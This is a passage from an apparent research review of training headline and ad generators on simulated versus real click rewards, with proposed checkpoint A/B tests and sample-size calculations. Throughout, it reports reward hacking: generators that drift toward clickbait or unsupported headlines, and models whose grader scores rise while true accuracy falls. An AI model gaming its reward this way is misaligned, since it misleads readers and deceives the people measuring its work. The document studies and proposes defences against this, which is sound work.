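When Chen and colleagues removed the faithfulness reward, the predicted CTR score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, while a separate score for how well the content supports the headline fell from 80.17 to 47.32. They call this reward hacking and describe the resulting headlines as clickbait or hallucinations. The drop is strong evidence that a reward learned from real clicks can favor headlines that the content does not support. But both scores were computed offline, so they do not show whether readers would have clicked those headlines.

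Rewarding purchases instead of clicks does not remove the problem. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator for Baidu's search ads to raise the predicted chance that showing an ad leads to a click and then a conversion, such as a purchase. Without safeguards on meaning or variety, this reward raised the predicted rate from 0.128% to 0.450%, but a combined score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.881 to 0.658, and a diversity score fell from 0.478 to 0.211.

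With every safeguard in place, the predicted rate was 0.203%, which eliminated about three quarters of the predicted gain. Much of that gain may have depended on text that broke the rules, although the safeguards could also have blocked legitimate improvements. One safeguard subtracts reward for repeating phrases frequently, as the Yale generator did with "shocking" in its headlines.

In live use, RELATE raised conversions per showing by 9.19% over an older production model, compared with 5.25% for an imitation model with rule-based corrections. Baidu's automated compliance screening passed 94% of RELATE's texts, 83% of the imitation model's and 73% of the older model's.

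*Beyond Quality* describes a headline generator at the Chinese content platform Xiaohongshu. Predicted CTR makes up only a fifth of its reward, and the rest comes from faithfulness, diversity, the number of headlines and a valid output format. Removing the faithfulness reward lowered the content-support score only from 76.7 to 75.1, although the headlines shared fewer words with the original text. The smaller weight on clicks may explain why the damage was milder than at Baidu, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

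The live system raised CTR by 1.4% and advertiser value, the platform's main measure of ad performance, by 4.0%. A simpler fine-tuned generator achieved about half of each gain. The full system added both synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the click reward's contribution.

### Leaving the final choice to live data

GESE first tries candidate headlines on real users with a bandit algorithm. A ranker, rather than the reward model, then chooses the headline each user sees, based on that user's profile and interests. Chen and colleagues tested several versions against the original headlines.

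| Version | Change in CTR |
|---|---|
| Imitation generator alone | −1.50% |
| Imitation generator with live selection | +1.37% |
| Reward-trained generator with live selection | +2.28% |
| Full GESE, with the personalized ranker | +2.57% |

Live selection added 2.9 percentage points, and training on the reward added another 0.9. The team did not report a live test of the reward-trained generator alone, so it is unclear whether its headlines would have beaten the originals without live data.

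Chen and colleagues also found that dwell time rose by 0.87%, which they present as evidence that the headlines were not clickbait. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on how they measured dwell time. If the figure is total time, the average time per click fell by about 2.4%, because total clicks rose by about 3.4% (CTR rose by 2.57% and showings by 0.79%). Such a small fall could mean that some headlines disappointed readers, or that they attracted people with only a mild interest in the subject.

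A Meta experiment shows that a learned ranker can be bad at picking a single winner. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used a ranker trained on past A/B tests to guide a language model without retraining the model. The model wrote five variants of a human-written text, the ranker ordered them, and the model used that order to write five more. After human review, the team tested 40 AI-refined versions of a promotional email and 10 human-written ones on 5.1 million recipients.

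The email the ranker placed first finished 43rd of the 50 in open rate. Yet the best AI-refined email beat the best human one by 45.1%, and similar tests of a push notification and another email gave leads of 46.7% and 36.2%. Some of the 45.1% lead arose because there were four times as many AI-refined emails as human ones, which gave the AI-refined group more chances to produce a winner.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the ranker is useful for choosing strong candidates to test. Its top 30 of the 50 emails included five of the six that beat the best human version. But a random 30 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time, so this result is weak evidence. The ranker had also already been used to select the AI-refined emails, which makes it harder to distinguish among them. Including AI emails written without the ranker would have made the test clearer.

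The team also measured how soon extra optimization stops helping. After one round of refinement, an independent reward model scored the new ad texts 0.355 points above the first drafts. After three rounds, that advantage fell to 0.160, while the score from the model guiding the refinement fell only from 0.317 to 0.277. The team therefore used a single round in the live system. Over-optimization can apparently begin within a few rounds of editing, even when the generator's weights don't change.

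### How Nextdoor kept its reward model current

Nextdoor's email subject lines from 2023 are an early example of the same approach. ChatGPT's lines alone reduced user sessions by 6.5% compared with the opening words of the post. Telling ChatGPT to extract a line from the post instead of writing a new one reduced the loss to 2.8%. Sessions increased only when Zeng and colleagues used their reward model to choose between ChatGPT's line and the opening words, which raised sessions by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%.

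The reward model picked the real winner 66.85% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a version of GPT-3.5 that the team only prompted. Always choosing the opening words would have been right about 60% of the time, since they won that share of the pairs in the data. The reported precision and recall imply that the reward model chose ChatGPT's line in only about 22% of cases. Much of the reward model's value probably came from keeping ChatGPT's weaker lines out of the emails.

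To detect changes in taste or in the posts, the team kept two comparison groups, one that received only the opening words and one that received only ChatGPT's lines. Every day, the team checked the reward model's predictions against clicks from these groups. If accuracy fell by more than 10%, it retrained the model on the new data.

This is a sensible defense against an outdated simulator, but the new clicks no longer provide a held-out test once they enter the training data. Average accuracy could also stay steady while the model gets worse at judging the lines it scores highest, which are the ones users receive.

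### Results and missing outcomes

| System | Reward source | Main safeguards | Live result | Outcomes not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama, Meta | Logged CTR of paired ad texts | Drift and length penalties, second reward model, human checks, advertiser approval | CTR +6.7% against an imitation model | Truthfulness, regret, purchases, return visits |
| Item titles, Taobao and Tmall | CTR in live tests of generated titles | Weights for gain and confidence, prompt against invented details | CTR +1.11% against human titles | Truthfulness, regret, return visits |
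| GESE, Baidu | Logged CTR | Faithfulness and diversity rewards, live selection | CTR +2.57%, dwell time +0.87% | Regret, return visits; truthfulness only offline |
| RELATE, Baidu | Predicted conversions | Rewards for correctness, compliance and diversity | Conversions per showing +9.19% | Regret, return visits; truthfulness only through screening and ratings |
| Diverse ad headlines, Xiaohongshu | Logged CTR | Faithfulness and diversity rewards, advertiser approval, blacklist | CTR +1.4%, advertiser value +4.0% | Regret, return visits; truthfulness only offline |
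| Promotional emails, Meta | Past A/B tests | One round of refinement, human review, live selection | Best AI-refined email +45.1% in opens against best human email | Truthfulness, regret, purchases, return visits |
| Subject lines, Nextdoor | CTR in A/B tests | Choice limited to two lines, daily accuracy checks | Sessions +1%, weekly active users +0.4% | Truthfulness, regret |

The rise in Nextdoor's weekly active users is the closest thing to evidence from any of these systems that people kept returning. None of the reports covers whether users felt they got what the text had led them to expect.

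The companies' own employees wrote or co-wrote all seven reports, and outsiders cannot rerun the live tests. The reports include failures, such as the drop in sessions caused by ChatGPT's unfiltered subject lines, but these serve as baselines for a system that succeeded. Companies have little reason to publish failed projects, especially ones that annoyed their users or advertisers.

Selective publication also inflates the published gains. Suppose a system truly raises CTR by 3% and many companies test such systems with the same precision as the AdLlama experiment. Only about 17% of the tests would show a statistically significant gain. If companies published only those, the average published gain would be nearly 8%.

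## How held-out A/B tests can detect the divergence

The companies' live tests compared a finished system with an alternative, so they could show that a system raised clicks, but not whether its simulated and real gains had diverged during training. To detect that, a publisher needs real results from several stages of optimization. Statistical theory explains why simulated results cannot replace them.

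### When simulated clicks can replace real ones

Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, set out conditions under which a test on simulated readers gives the right answer about real ones. Suppose that a test compares two versions of a headline. *W* is 0 or 1 depending on the version, *X* stands for known facts such as the headline's length, *Y* is the real outcome, and *Y*\* is the simulator's prediction. The main condition is surrogacy:

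*Y* ⊥ *W* | *X*, *Y*\*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Among headlines with the same *X* and the same prediction, knowing the version must not help predict clicks. For example, if a question and a statement both have a predicted click rate of 1%, real readers must click them equally often on average.

The other condition is comparability:

*Y* ⊥ *P* | *X*, *Y*\*

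*P* is 0 in the human test that supplies real clicks and 1 in the simulated test. A given prediction must correspond to the same real click rate in both tests. The human data must also cover the kinds of headlines and predictions that occur in the simulated test. Statisticians call this second requirement overlap.

If both conditions hold, the predictions can be far off and still be useful. The publisher corrects them with a calibration function learned from the human test:

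μ(*x*, *y*\*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Y*\* = *y*\*, *P* = 0]

This is the average real click rate of headlines with a given prediction. If headlines with a predicted rate of 2% really average 1.1%, the function turns 2% into 1.1%. The estimated effect of version 1 is the difference between the calibrated averages:

τ = E[μ(*X*, *Y*\*) | *W* = 1, *P* = 1] − E[μ(*X*, *Y*\*) | *W* = 0, *P* = 1]

The publisher can check surrogacy with past A/B tests by fitting the calibration function on some of them, applying it to the others, and averaging the error *Y* − μ for each version. Under surrogacy, both averages should be close to zero. An average clearly different from zero refutes surrogacy, provided that the function fits the data well. Averages near zero do not confirm it, because the next kind of headline may behave differently.

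Checking only the overall average would be even weaker. Suppose the function predicts 1.00% for every headline, but the actual rates are 1.06% for statements and 0.94% for questions. With equal numbers of each, the overall error is zero, even though the predictions completely omit the effect of asking a question.

### How much of a real effect the simulator recovered

Persson and colleagues applied this framework to 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They used gpt-4o-mini as the simulator and averaged ten answers per headline. They then tried three calibration methods, fitting each on different tests from the ones they applied it to.

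| Estimate | Effect of a question on CTR, in percentage points | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw simulator | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibration with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Estimates from the raw simulator and the linear calibration differed significantly from the real effect. Those from the two flexible methods did not, so Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration closes the gap to within sampling error. But the flexible methods recovered only about two thirds of the effect, and their estimates were noisier. The random forest's result is compatible with recovering anywhere from less than a fifth of the effect to all of it.

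They also fitted the calibrations on the earliest 80% of the tests and checked the average error on the latest 20%. The linear calibration failed, with an average error 3.8 standard errors from zero. The flexible ones passed, with average errors 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors from zero.

### Why success on past headlines does not carry over

To show the limits of such checks, Persson and colleagues simulated a calibration learned on past treatments and applied to a new one, part of whose effect bypassed the simulator. The estimate for the new treatment was 0.14 below its true effect of 0.72. The estimate for the old treatment was also wrong, at 0.12 above its true effect of 0.30, which makes the contrast between the two less clear. Because the errors had opposite signs, subtracting the past error would have made the new estimate worse.

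An optimized generator keeps producing new treatments, but some optimization would, in principle, leave a calibration intact. For example, choosing the best of *n* drafts selects on the score alone, so the chosen drafts are no worse than others with the same score. A calibration fitted to the starting model's drafts would therefore correctly discount the chosen drafts' high scores.

Strong selection produces scores so high that hardly any calibration data exists for them. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of 1,000 drafts scores 3.2 standard deviations above average. Persson and colleagues' full set of 3,603 paired tests contains 7,206 headlines, and only about four of them would score that high.

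Training the generator can also change which headlines receive a given score. High scores might at first go mostly to vivid human stories and later to headlines that combine several favored words, but the old calibration would treat both kinds alike. Each new version of the generator may therefore need a new test, even if the simulator has not changed. Persson and colleagues consider surrogacy most plausible for a simulator trained on the outcomes of similar treatments. That favors simulators trained on clicks over those that are only prompted, but the advantage shrinks as the generator moves away from the headlines in the log.

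Replaying an old archive can't test the generator's new headlines, because the archive has no click counts for them. Using the count from the most similar old headline assumes that the change in wording doesn't affect clicks, but the test is meant to check whether it does. Using a simulator's prediction instead brings back the errors that the test was supposed to find.

The Upworthy data also show that theory can guarantee little about error when distributions overlap little. Persson and colleagues found that the distributions of the early and late question tests overlapped by only about 18%. Their worst-case limit on the resulting error was 3.30, which is uninformative because two click rates can never differ by more than 1. The actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points, which they attribute partly to a general shift in click rates that affected both versions alike and so canceled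 out. An error tied to a cue that only the optimized headlines contain would not cancel.

### Whether simulated gains track real gains across tests

A publisher that relies on simulated gains needs to know whether changes with larger simulated gains also tend to have larger real gains. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calls this trial-level surrogacy. He proves that the condition above can hold within every test while simulated effects give no information about real effects across tests, and that the reverse is also possible. Checking for trial-level surrogacy therefore requires a set of past changes, each with both a simulated and a real result.

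Schultzberg assembled 183 such changes from the Upworthy archive. For each headline, gpt-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly it told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, differences in these ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in click effects. Noise would have hidden only about a third of the relationship, so imprecise measurement was not the main reason the ratings predicted clicks poorly. He also derived a rule for releasing a change without a live test if the risk that its real effect is zero or negative is at most 10%. To meet that limit, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on the 100-point scale, so every change still required an A/B test.

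The result shows that a precise and sensible-looking quality score can be almost useless for predicting clicks. It does not show how well a click simulator would do, because the ratings measured informativeness, not expected clicks.

Schultzberg also describes how a judge model can reverse a result by scoring one version more harshly than the other. In his example, the new version truly raises quality by 2.0 points, but the judge recognizes 90% of good outputs from the old version and only 87% from the new one. The measured effect is therefore a loss of 0.25 points, and scoring more outputs makes that estimate more precise without correcting it. Optimizing against a simulator would tend to cause the opposite error, because it favors the styles that the simulator overrates.

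Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, compared simulated and real click effects in 67 marketing tests from a large online store. For each test, a general-purpose language model simulated how 1,000 customers would respond to both versions, with each customer based on a real participant's profile. The simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the typical real effect.

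The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 70% of the 67 tests, while always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same real test would agree on the direction only 69% of the time. That implies that even a forecaster who knew every true direction would match the noisy results in at most about 81% of tests. Because 57% and 81% are so close, 67 tests are too few to show whether the simulator can predict direction better than always guessing an improvement.

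Hut and Masoero then used customers' behavior before each test to correct the scale of the predictions. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold, making the typical error roughly nine times smaller. Because most real effects were small, predicting no effect would probably also have had a low error. A publisher validating a headline simulator should therefore compare it with a forecast of no effect, since a small error doesn't prove that the simulator can identify the better headline.

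### A proposed checkpoint test

The following protocol is a proposal. It would measure simulated and real gains together while optimization grows stronger.

1. Save versions of the generator, called checkpoints, at increasing distances from the starting model. If the publisher instead picks the best of *n* drafts, use increasing values of *n*, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256.
2. For each of a set of new articles, let the starting model and every checkpoint write a headline from the same prompt. Editors may reject false or offensive headlines, but they should apply the same rules to all versions and record every rejection. Otherwise, their screening could hide the damage.
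3. Show the headlines for each article to randomly assigned readers during the same period. Fix the number of showings in advance and don't stop early.
4. Calculate each checkpoint's simulated and real gain over the starting model. Convert the simulated gain to percentage points of CTR with a calibration function fitted to earlier tests, and plot both gains against the strength of optimization.
5. Count surface cues in a large sample of each checkpoint's drafts. The seven cues that Jung and An measured are a good start, but the count should also cover the most frequent words, because nobody may think to look for a word like "shocking".
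6. Keep the results out of the training data for both the simulator and the generator.

Experiments on other tasks show why several checkpoints are necessary. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, where a grader model rewarded its answers by scoring them against a checklist. On a separate health benchmark, both the training score and the true score rose until about step 240, when the true score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training score had reached 72%, but the true score had fallen to about 28%. A single test at the end would have missed the better checkpoint near step 240.

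Damage can also start much earlier. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained for 476 steps. Its true accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while its reward rose. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer and used more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points. The first checkpoints should therefore come within the first few percent of training.

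The plot can show several patterns, which call for different responses.

| Real gain as the simulated gain rises | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as the calibration predicted | No visible divergence so far | Continue, and test the next checkpoint |
| Rises more slowly than predicted | The simulator overrates the headlines it favors, but they are still improving | Continue with care and recalibrate on separate tests |
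| Levels off | Training mostly exploits cues that readers ignore | Look for cues that are becoming more common, and stop adding optimization |
| Falls | Training favors cues that put readers off | Return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the simulator |

A held-out A/B result that stays flat while the simulator's score rises deserves as much attention as one that falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a prompt change that raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the model to mimic the right vocabulary. The model became no more precise at its task of finding defects. Because nothing got worse, a check that looked only for declines would have missed the problem.

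All the checkpoints on one plot should come from the same training run. Schultzberg shows that combining two groups of changes can produce a squared correlation of 0.81 between simulated and real effects, even when the two are unrelated within each group. For example, headlines from a much better language model might score higher with the simulator and win more clicks. Adding that model to the plot would then make the simulator look reliable even if it could not tell one checkpoint from the next.

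The sixth step is the easiest to neglect, because real clicks are valuable training data. A publisher can train on some of them and still keep a held-out test by randomly dividing new articles into a training group and a held-out group, and by releasing old held-out results for training after newer ones have replaced them.

Choosing a checkpoint by its live result also tends to overstate its CTR. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, with a CTR of 1.0%, and each gets 163,000 showings. The one with the best result will appear, on average, about 0.03 percentage points better than it is. A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint would remove this bias.

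### How many readers the test needs

Suppose that the starting model's headlines have a CTR of 1.0%, and the publisher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of showings for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.011 × 0.989) / (0.011 − 0.010)² ≈ 163,000

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. In Persson and colleagues' paired tests, the median headline had about 3,200 showings, about one-fiftieth of the number needed.

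Pooling results across articles makes the test practical. Fifty-one articles are enough if each provides 3,200 showings of the starting model's headline and 3,200 of the checkpoint's. The publisher should calculate the difference within each article and then average the differences, so that a popular article does not distort the comparison.

This calculation assumes that the effect is similar across articles. If the true effect varies between articles with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the chance of detecting an average gain of 0.1 points falls from 80% to about 60%. Returning to 80% would take about 82 articles. Adding articles would help more than adding readers per article, because extra readers would not average out the differences between articles.

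Testing five checkpoints against the starting model raises the total further. The publisher can keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% by dividing the significance level by five, which raises the requirement to about 243,000 showings for each of the six versions, or 1.5 million in all. The Upworthy archive averages about 19 million showings a month. A publisher of that size could collect the data in a few days if it had enough articles, but a small local newspaper might need months.

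A much smaller test can refute a large simulated gain. If the calibrated simulator predicts a rise from 1.0% to 1.3%, but the true gain is zero, about 17,000 showings per version give an 80% chance of ruling out the predicted rise. That takes five or six articles of typical size, or about nine if the effect varies as above. A test this small could show that the simulator's predictions no longer match readers' behavior, but not whether the checkpoint is slightly better or slightly worse than the starting model.

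Small losses are the hardest to detect, and cue counts can help find them. If training raised the share of question headlines from 30% to 60%, and the effect Persson and colleagues measured held, average CTR would fall by about 0.035 percentage points. Detecting that loss from clicks alone would take about 1.3 million showings per version. Counting question marks in a few hundred drafts would immediately reveal the increase in questions, although earlier click tests are needed to know that questions lower CTR.

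A live test puts few clicks at risk compared with adopting a generator untested. If a new generator lowers CTR by 0.1 percentage points, showing its headlines 163,000 times in a test loses about 163 clicks, while adopting it untested for 100 million showings would lose 100,000. Persson and colleagues formalize this trade-off and find that a live test is worth more when a wrong decision would cause large losses and when the treatment is unlike those used for calibration. Both conditions are likely to hold for a heavily optimized generator that will write all of a site's headlines.

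### Effects that shift over time

Comparing this month's checkpoint with last month's results for the starting model would save traffic, but it would be unreliable because click rates change over time. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) sorted Upworthy headlines into groups with similar meanings and found that a group's click rate typically changed by about 15% from one month to the next. That is more than the 10% improvement in the sample-size example.

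The difference between two versions can also change over time. Parikh and colleagues tried to estimate what the result of one headline test would be in other months from how other comparisons changed. Suppose headline style C beats style D by 0.2 points in January and 0.3 points in July. If all effects grow in the same proportion, style A's lead of 0.1 points over style B in January should become 0.15 points in July.

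In one Upworthy trial, this method's predictions followed the real monthly effects closely, with a correlation of 0.97. In another, the correlation was −0.87, so the predictions tended to move in the opposite direction from the real effects. The starting effect in that second trial was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the method had little signal to use. A simpler method that tracked only overall click levels gave more precise estimates but followed the monthly changes poorly in both trials.

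Preferences between headlines may be more stable than click levels. Jung and An trained simulators only on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluated them on headline pairs from 2015. Pair accuracy was lower than with training on all the earlier data, by 4.1 points for a click-trained 8B model and 3.3 points for a simple classifier. Training the classifier on an equally small sample of recent pairs lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, and the rest of its drop could be due to chance.

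A good result from the checkpoint test may therefore hold for some time, but nobody can predict how long. The publisher should repeat the comparison with the starting model at intervals, even if the generator has not changed.

### Continued checks after launch

Once a simulator has passed, a publisher may let it approve headlines without a live test and keep A/B tests for doubtful cases. Real results then become scarce where the publisher relies on the simulator most. In a simulation by Schultzberg, a team considered 150 changes per round and released the highest-scoring ones untested. At first, fewer than 6% of these releases failed to help, within the promised limit of 10%. In the seventh round, he introduced a form of reward hacking in which very large score gains reduced the real benefit. The share of releases that failed to help rose to 31%, or about six per round.

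Monitoring the doubtful cases that still went to A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs, because changes with moderate scores behaved almost as before. Testing a random 40% of the changes that the team would otherwise have released untested revealed it in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds. These tests, which Schultzberg calls audits, don't have to delay publication, because the publisher can release the new version to most readers and keep showing the old one to a small random group.

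For headlines, this means some of the simulator's most confident choices should always go to a live test. A publisher with many headlines a day could audit less than 40% and still collect results quickly.

### What a click test cannot detect

A click test does not show whether a headline was true, whether the article disappointed readers, or whether they came back, so those outcomes need separate measures. Persson and colleagues point out that simulated clicks can predict long-term results only if they represent real clicks and real clicks represent long-term value.

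The test can also miss effects on clicks that build up over time, such as readers tiring of a style once the whole site adopts it. To measure these effects, the publisher could assign each reader to one generator for several weeks instead of reassigning readers for each article.

If most visitors open only one article, a livelier headline may also take clicks from other articles on the page and leave the site's total unchanged. Assigning readers to different generators and comparing their total clicks per visit would reveal this.

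The test can miss rare failures. If a checkpoint invents a quotation in 1% of its headlines, a sample of 51 headlines has a 60% chance of containing no invented quotations. If one does appear, it might even raise the checkpoint's measured CTR.

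## Is a simulated reward safer or worse than real clicks?

Real clicks would also reward an invented quotation if it made readers curious, so they are not automatically safer than a simulated reward. Without an experiment that trains the same headline generator on both rewards, the choice depends on which errors each one leads to, how soon a publisher can correct them, and who is harmed in the meantime.

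### Arguments for a simulated reward

A simulator spares readers the bad drafts a generator writes during training. It is also fast. Jung and An's count-trained model took about eight minutes on one Apple computer to score the roughly 19,000 headlines in their later tests. Testing that many on real readers at Upworthy's average traffic would take about 67 million showings.

Training against a simulator only delays the point at which readers see the generator's headlines, and without a live test they then see them across the whole site at once. The simulator can also score 1,000 drafts in under half a minute, and with that many drafts its errors have more influence on which one is chosen.

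A publisher can also freeze a simulator and inspect it, for example by scoring thousands of headline pairs that differ in a single cue, which nobody can do with real readers. However, a frozen simulator repeats the same mistakes in every round, which makes them easier for a generator to learn. Inspection shows which cues the simulator favors, but only tests on readers show whether they favor the same cues. A simulator on another company's servers may not stay frozen, because a software update can change its answers.

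A third argument is that a simulator asked to judge headlines may reflect what people say they like, which could count against clickbait. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, described an initial survey in which 80% of the time Facebook users preferred headlines that helped them decide, before clicking, whether to read an article. Language models learn from text that includes such opinions, so the simulator might mark down headlines that one trained on clicks would favor.

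This argument is a conjecture, because Jung and An did not ask people which headlines they liked and so could not check whether the models' answers matched human opinions. When asked, the 8B model favored question headlines, which lost clicks, and nothing suggests that this preference protects readers. Researchers could test the argument by asking people and a model Facebook's survey question about the same headlines. A model whose answers matched people's would be useful even if it predicted clicks badly.

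### Arguments for real clicks

Real clicks correct a simulator's errors. If a simulator overrates a cue that puts readers off, the click counts will eventually show it. But real clicks also reward clickbait when it works. The Yale generator learned from real click results, and it filled its headlines with the word "shocking".

Live testing also limits how many drafts a publisher can try, and so how far it can exploit any flaw in the reward. Upworthy's editors drafted up to 25 headlines for a story, but Nieman Lab reports that they tested an average of 4.3. The best of four drafts typically scores about 1 standard deviation above average, while the best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 above. Testing 1,000 headlines for one article at Upworthy's average traffic per headline would take 3.6 million showings.

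This protection largely disappears when a publisher trains a model on accumulated test results. Each test may compare only four headlines, but the training draws on thousands of tests. Meta's AdLlama, for example, learned from about 7 million pairs of ads.

The main practical objection to real clicks is that they are slow to arrive and noisy. Ye and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating tests with Upworthy's recorded click rates. With an average of 50 showings per headline, a bandit that used only live clicks collected 6.4% fewer clicks than a policy of always showing the simulator's top-ranked headline, but with 1,000 it collected 2.7% more. The two performed equally somewhere between 400 and 600 showings. People wrote all of these headlines, so the bandit would probably need fewer showings to overtake the simulator on headlines that a generator had optimized against it.

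Live tests are also experiments on the public. Tests accounted for 22.9% of all showings Upworthy recorded. Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2021), in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*, point out that web users take part in such tests without knowing. In their preliminary simulation of a social network, A/B testing also made the circulating content more uniform. For most readers the harm is only a duller headline, but a false headline can mislead readers even if it is soon dropped from the test.

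### How far clicks can depart from value

In August 2014, Facebook began using two signals to distinguish stories people valued from those they only clicked. El-Arini and Tang explained that clickbait posts drew many clicks, so the ranking system showed them to more people. The new signals were whether people spent time away reading after clicking or came straight back, and how many people liked, commented on or shared a story compared with how many clicked it.

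Fortune (2016) asked whether Facebook should follow what people do or what they say they want. The 2014 signals were a compromise, since they measured behavior but included what people did after clicking. In a later *News Feed FYI* post, from August 2016, Facebook wrote that the change had helped but that publishers' pages still relied on clickbait.

However, withholding information does not always win clicks. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) note that lab and field experiments comparing vague headlines with informative ones have reached conflicting results, and they propose a theory based on the psychology of curiosity to reconcile them. A click reward might therefore push a generator toward vagueness on some stories and away from it on others. A publisher could track these shifts with the automatic scale they developed to measure how concrete a headline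 is.

A misleading headline could also leave people misinformed even if they click and read to the end, and neither clicks nor reading time would reveal that harm. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports experiments with 629 and 1,674 participants. People recognized and understood the most when they read the full article under an accurate headline. Corrective information in the article was probably not enough to undo the effect of a clickbait headline.

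### A model of competition for engagement

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what happens when many creators compete for a platform's recommendations. Each creator chooses an amount of quality *q* and an amount of gaming tricks *g*, such as sensational wording. In their main example:

- engagement = *q* + *g*
- benefit to the reader = *q* − *g*/*t* + α
- cost to the creator = *q* + γ*g*

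Here *t* is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of content made without extra effort, and γ < 1 is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The reader would reject any item with a benefit below zero, and the platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among the rest.

Suppose that *t* and α are both 1 and tricks are free. An item with neither extra quality nor tricks gives the reader a benefit of 1. Its creator can add one unit of tricks, which raises engagement from 0 to 1 and lowers the benefit to 0. A rival who invests 0.5 in quality can add 1.5 units of tricks, which brings engagement to 2 but leaves the reader with a benefit of 0 despite the higher quality. If the platform chose items at random instead of by engagement, creators would gain nothing from tricks and would not use them, so the reader would keep the benefit of 1.

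Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves readers worse off than random choice whenever all readers have the same tolerance and α is positive. In another version of the model, with two kinds of readers, either method can leave readers better off than the other. They also give an example with many levels of tolerance where ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator targets a small group and invests little.

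In the model, when readers are alike, making tricks easier raises the average quality of what people consume, because creators put less effort into tricks and more into quality. A headline generator makes tricks nearly effortless but cannot improve the article, so this benefit would appear only if the publisher put the savings into better reporting. The model also assumes that readers can judge an item before consuming it. Real readers often realize that a headline was misleading only after they click, so the loss could be larger than the model predicts.

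### What happens after AI-assisted headlines

Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* provides the most direct recent figures, covering tests from January to June 2025. Winning AI-assisted headlines raised clicks by an average of 55% and engaged clicks, which are followed by a sustained period of active reading, by 68%. In tests without AI, the winners raised clicks by 50% and engaged clicks by 54%.

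Dividing 1.68 by 1.55 gives 1.08, so the share of clicks that led to sustained reading rose by about 8% with AI assistance. Without AI, it rose by about 3%. If AI assistance had mainly produced clickbait, that share should have fallen.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Newsrooms decided when to use AI and flagged it themselves, and Chartbeat sells the tool. The software picks winners using engagement as well as clicks, so a headline that attracted readers and then lost them was less likely to win. The figures are therefore weak evidence about a generator rewarded for clicks alone. In the tests that used AI, the AI headlines won about as often as the originals (27% versus 26%).

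The evidence on trust is more about how headlines are labeled than how their generators are optimized. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, cites research in which audiences trusted AI-generated headlines less than headlines attributed to human reporters and considered them less accurate. A publisher that discloses its use of a headline generator could face this reaction whether it optimized the generator with simulated rewards or real clicks.

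Return visits can be measured, but doing so takes time. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* describes a field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that reminded readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, but daily visits immediately rose by 2.5%. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, equivalent to a drop of about a third in the cancellation rate. Trust and loyalty can move in opposite directions, so a publisher that measures only one may miss a change in the other.

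Those figures imply that cancellations fell from about 3.3% to 2.2%. Detecting a change that large takes the five months and about 3,500 subscribers in each group. Retention could therefore serve as an occasional check on a headline generator, but not as the reward for each draft. *AI in the Newsroom*, a registered trial at a regional newspaper that runs until August 2027, will measure clicks and engagement after the click for articles written by journalists, by language models or by both. It tests whole articles, so it will not isolate the effect of headlines.

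### Why a click-trained simulator can have both faults

The gap between simulated and real clicks and the gap between clicks and value add up. If *S* is a headline's simulated score, *C* its real appeal to clickers and *V* its value to readers, all on the same scale, the total error is

*S* − *V* = (*S* − *C*) + (*C* − *V*)

A simulator trained on clicks can mispredict them, and clicks are themselves an imperfect measure of reader satisfaction. Training on live clicks avoids the first problem but not the second. Suppose a teaser phrase raises the click rate by 0.2 percentage points but disappoints readers. Suppose also that capital letters have no effect, but the simulator predicts they will add 0.1 points. Training on live clicks would encourage only the teaser, while training on the simulator would encourage the capitals too.

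More click data would correct the error about capitals but not the one about the teaser. The two gaps can also cancel out if the simulator underrates effective clickbait, but a publisher cannot count on that. The choice of archive also matters. Ottaviani and colleagues write that Upworthy coined much of what people now recognize as clickbait style, so a simulator trained on Upworthy's tests learns which versions of that style won clicks.

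### Starting from predictions and correcting them live

Ye and colleagues designed LOLA (LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm) to treat each simulator prediction like the result of a small earlier test, so live clicks can outweigh it.

1. Fine-tune a simulator on past tests, and have it predict a click rate *p* for each headline of a new article.
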